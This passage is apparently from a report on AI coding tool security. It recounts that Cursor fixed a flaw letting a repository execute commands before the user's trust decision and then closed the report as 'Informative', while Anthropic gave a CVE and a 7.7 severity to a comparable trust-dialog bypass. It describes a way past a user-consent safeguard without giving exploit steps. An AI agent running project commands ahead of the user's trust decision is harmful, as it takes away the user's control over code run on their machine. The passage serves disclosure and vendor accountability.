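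Over the summer Cursor had also fixed a flaw that let a project run commands before the user decided whether to trust it. Mascellino (2026), in *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust*, reports that Cursor fixed it in three days and then closed the report as Informative. Anthropic had assigned a CVE and a severity score of 7.7 to a flaw that skipped its own trust dialog. Anyone who judged Cursor's flaw by its Informative status would have thought there was nothing to fix.
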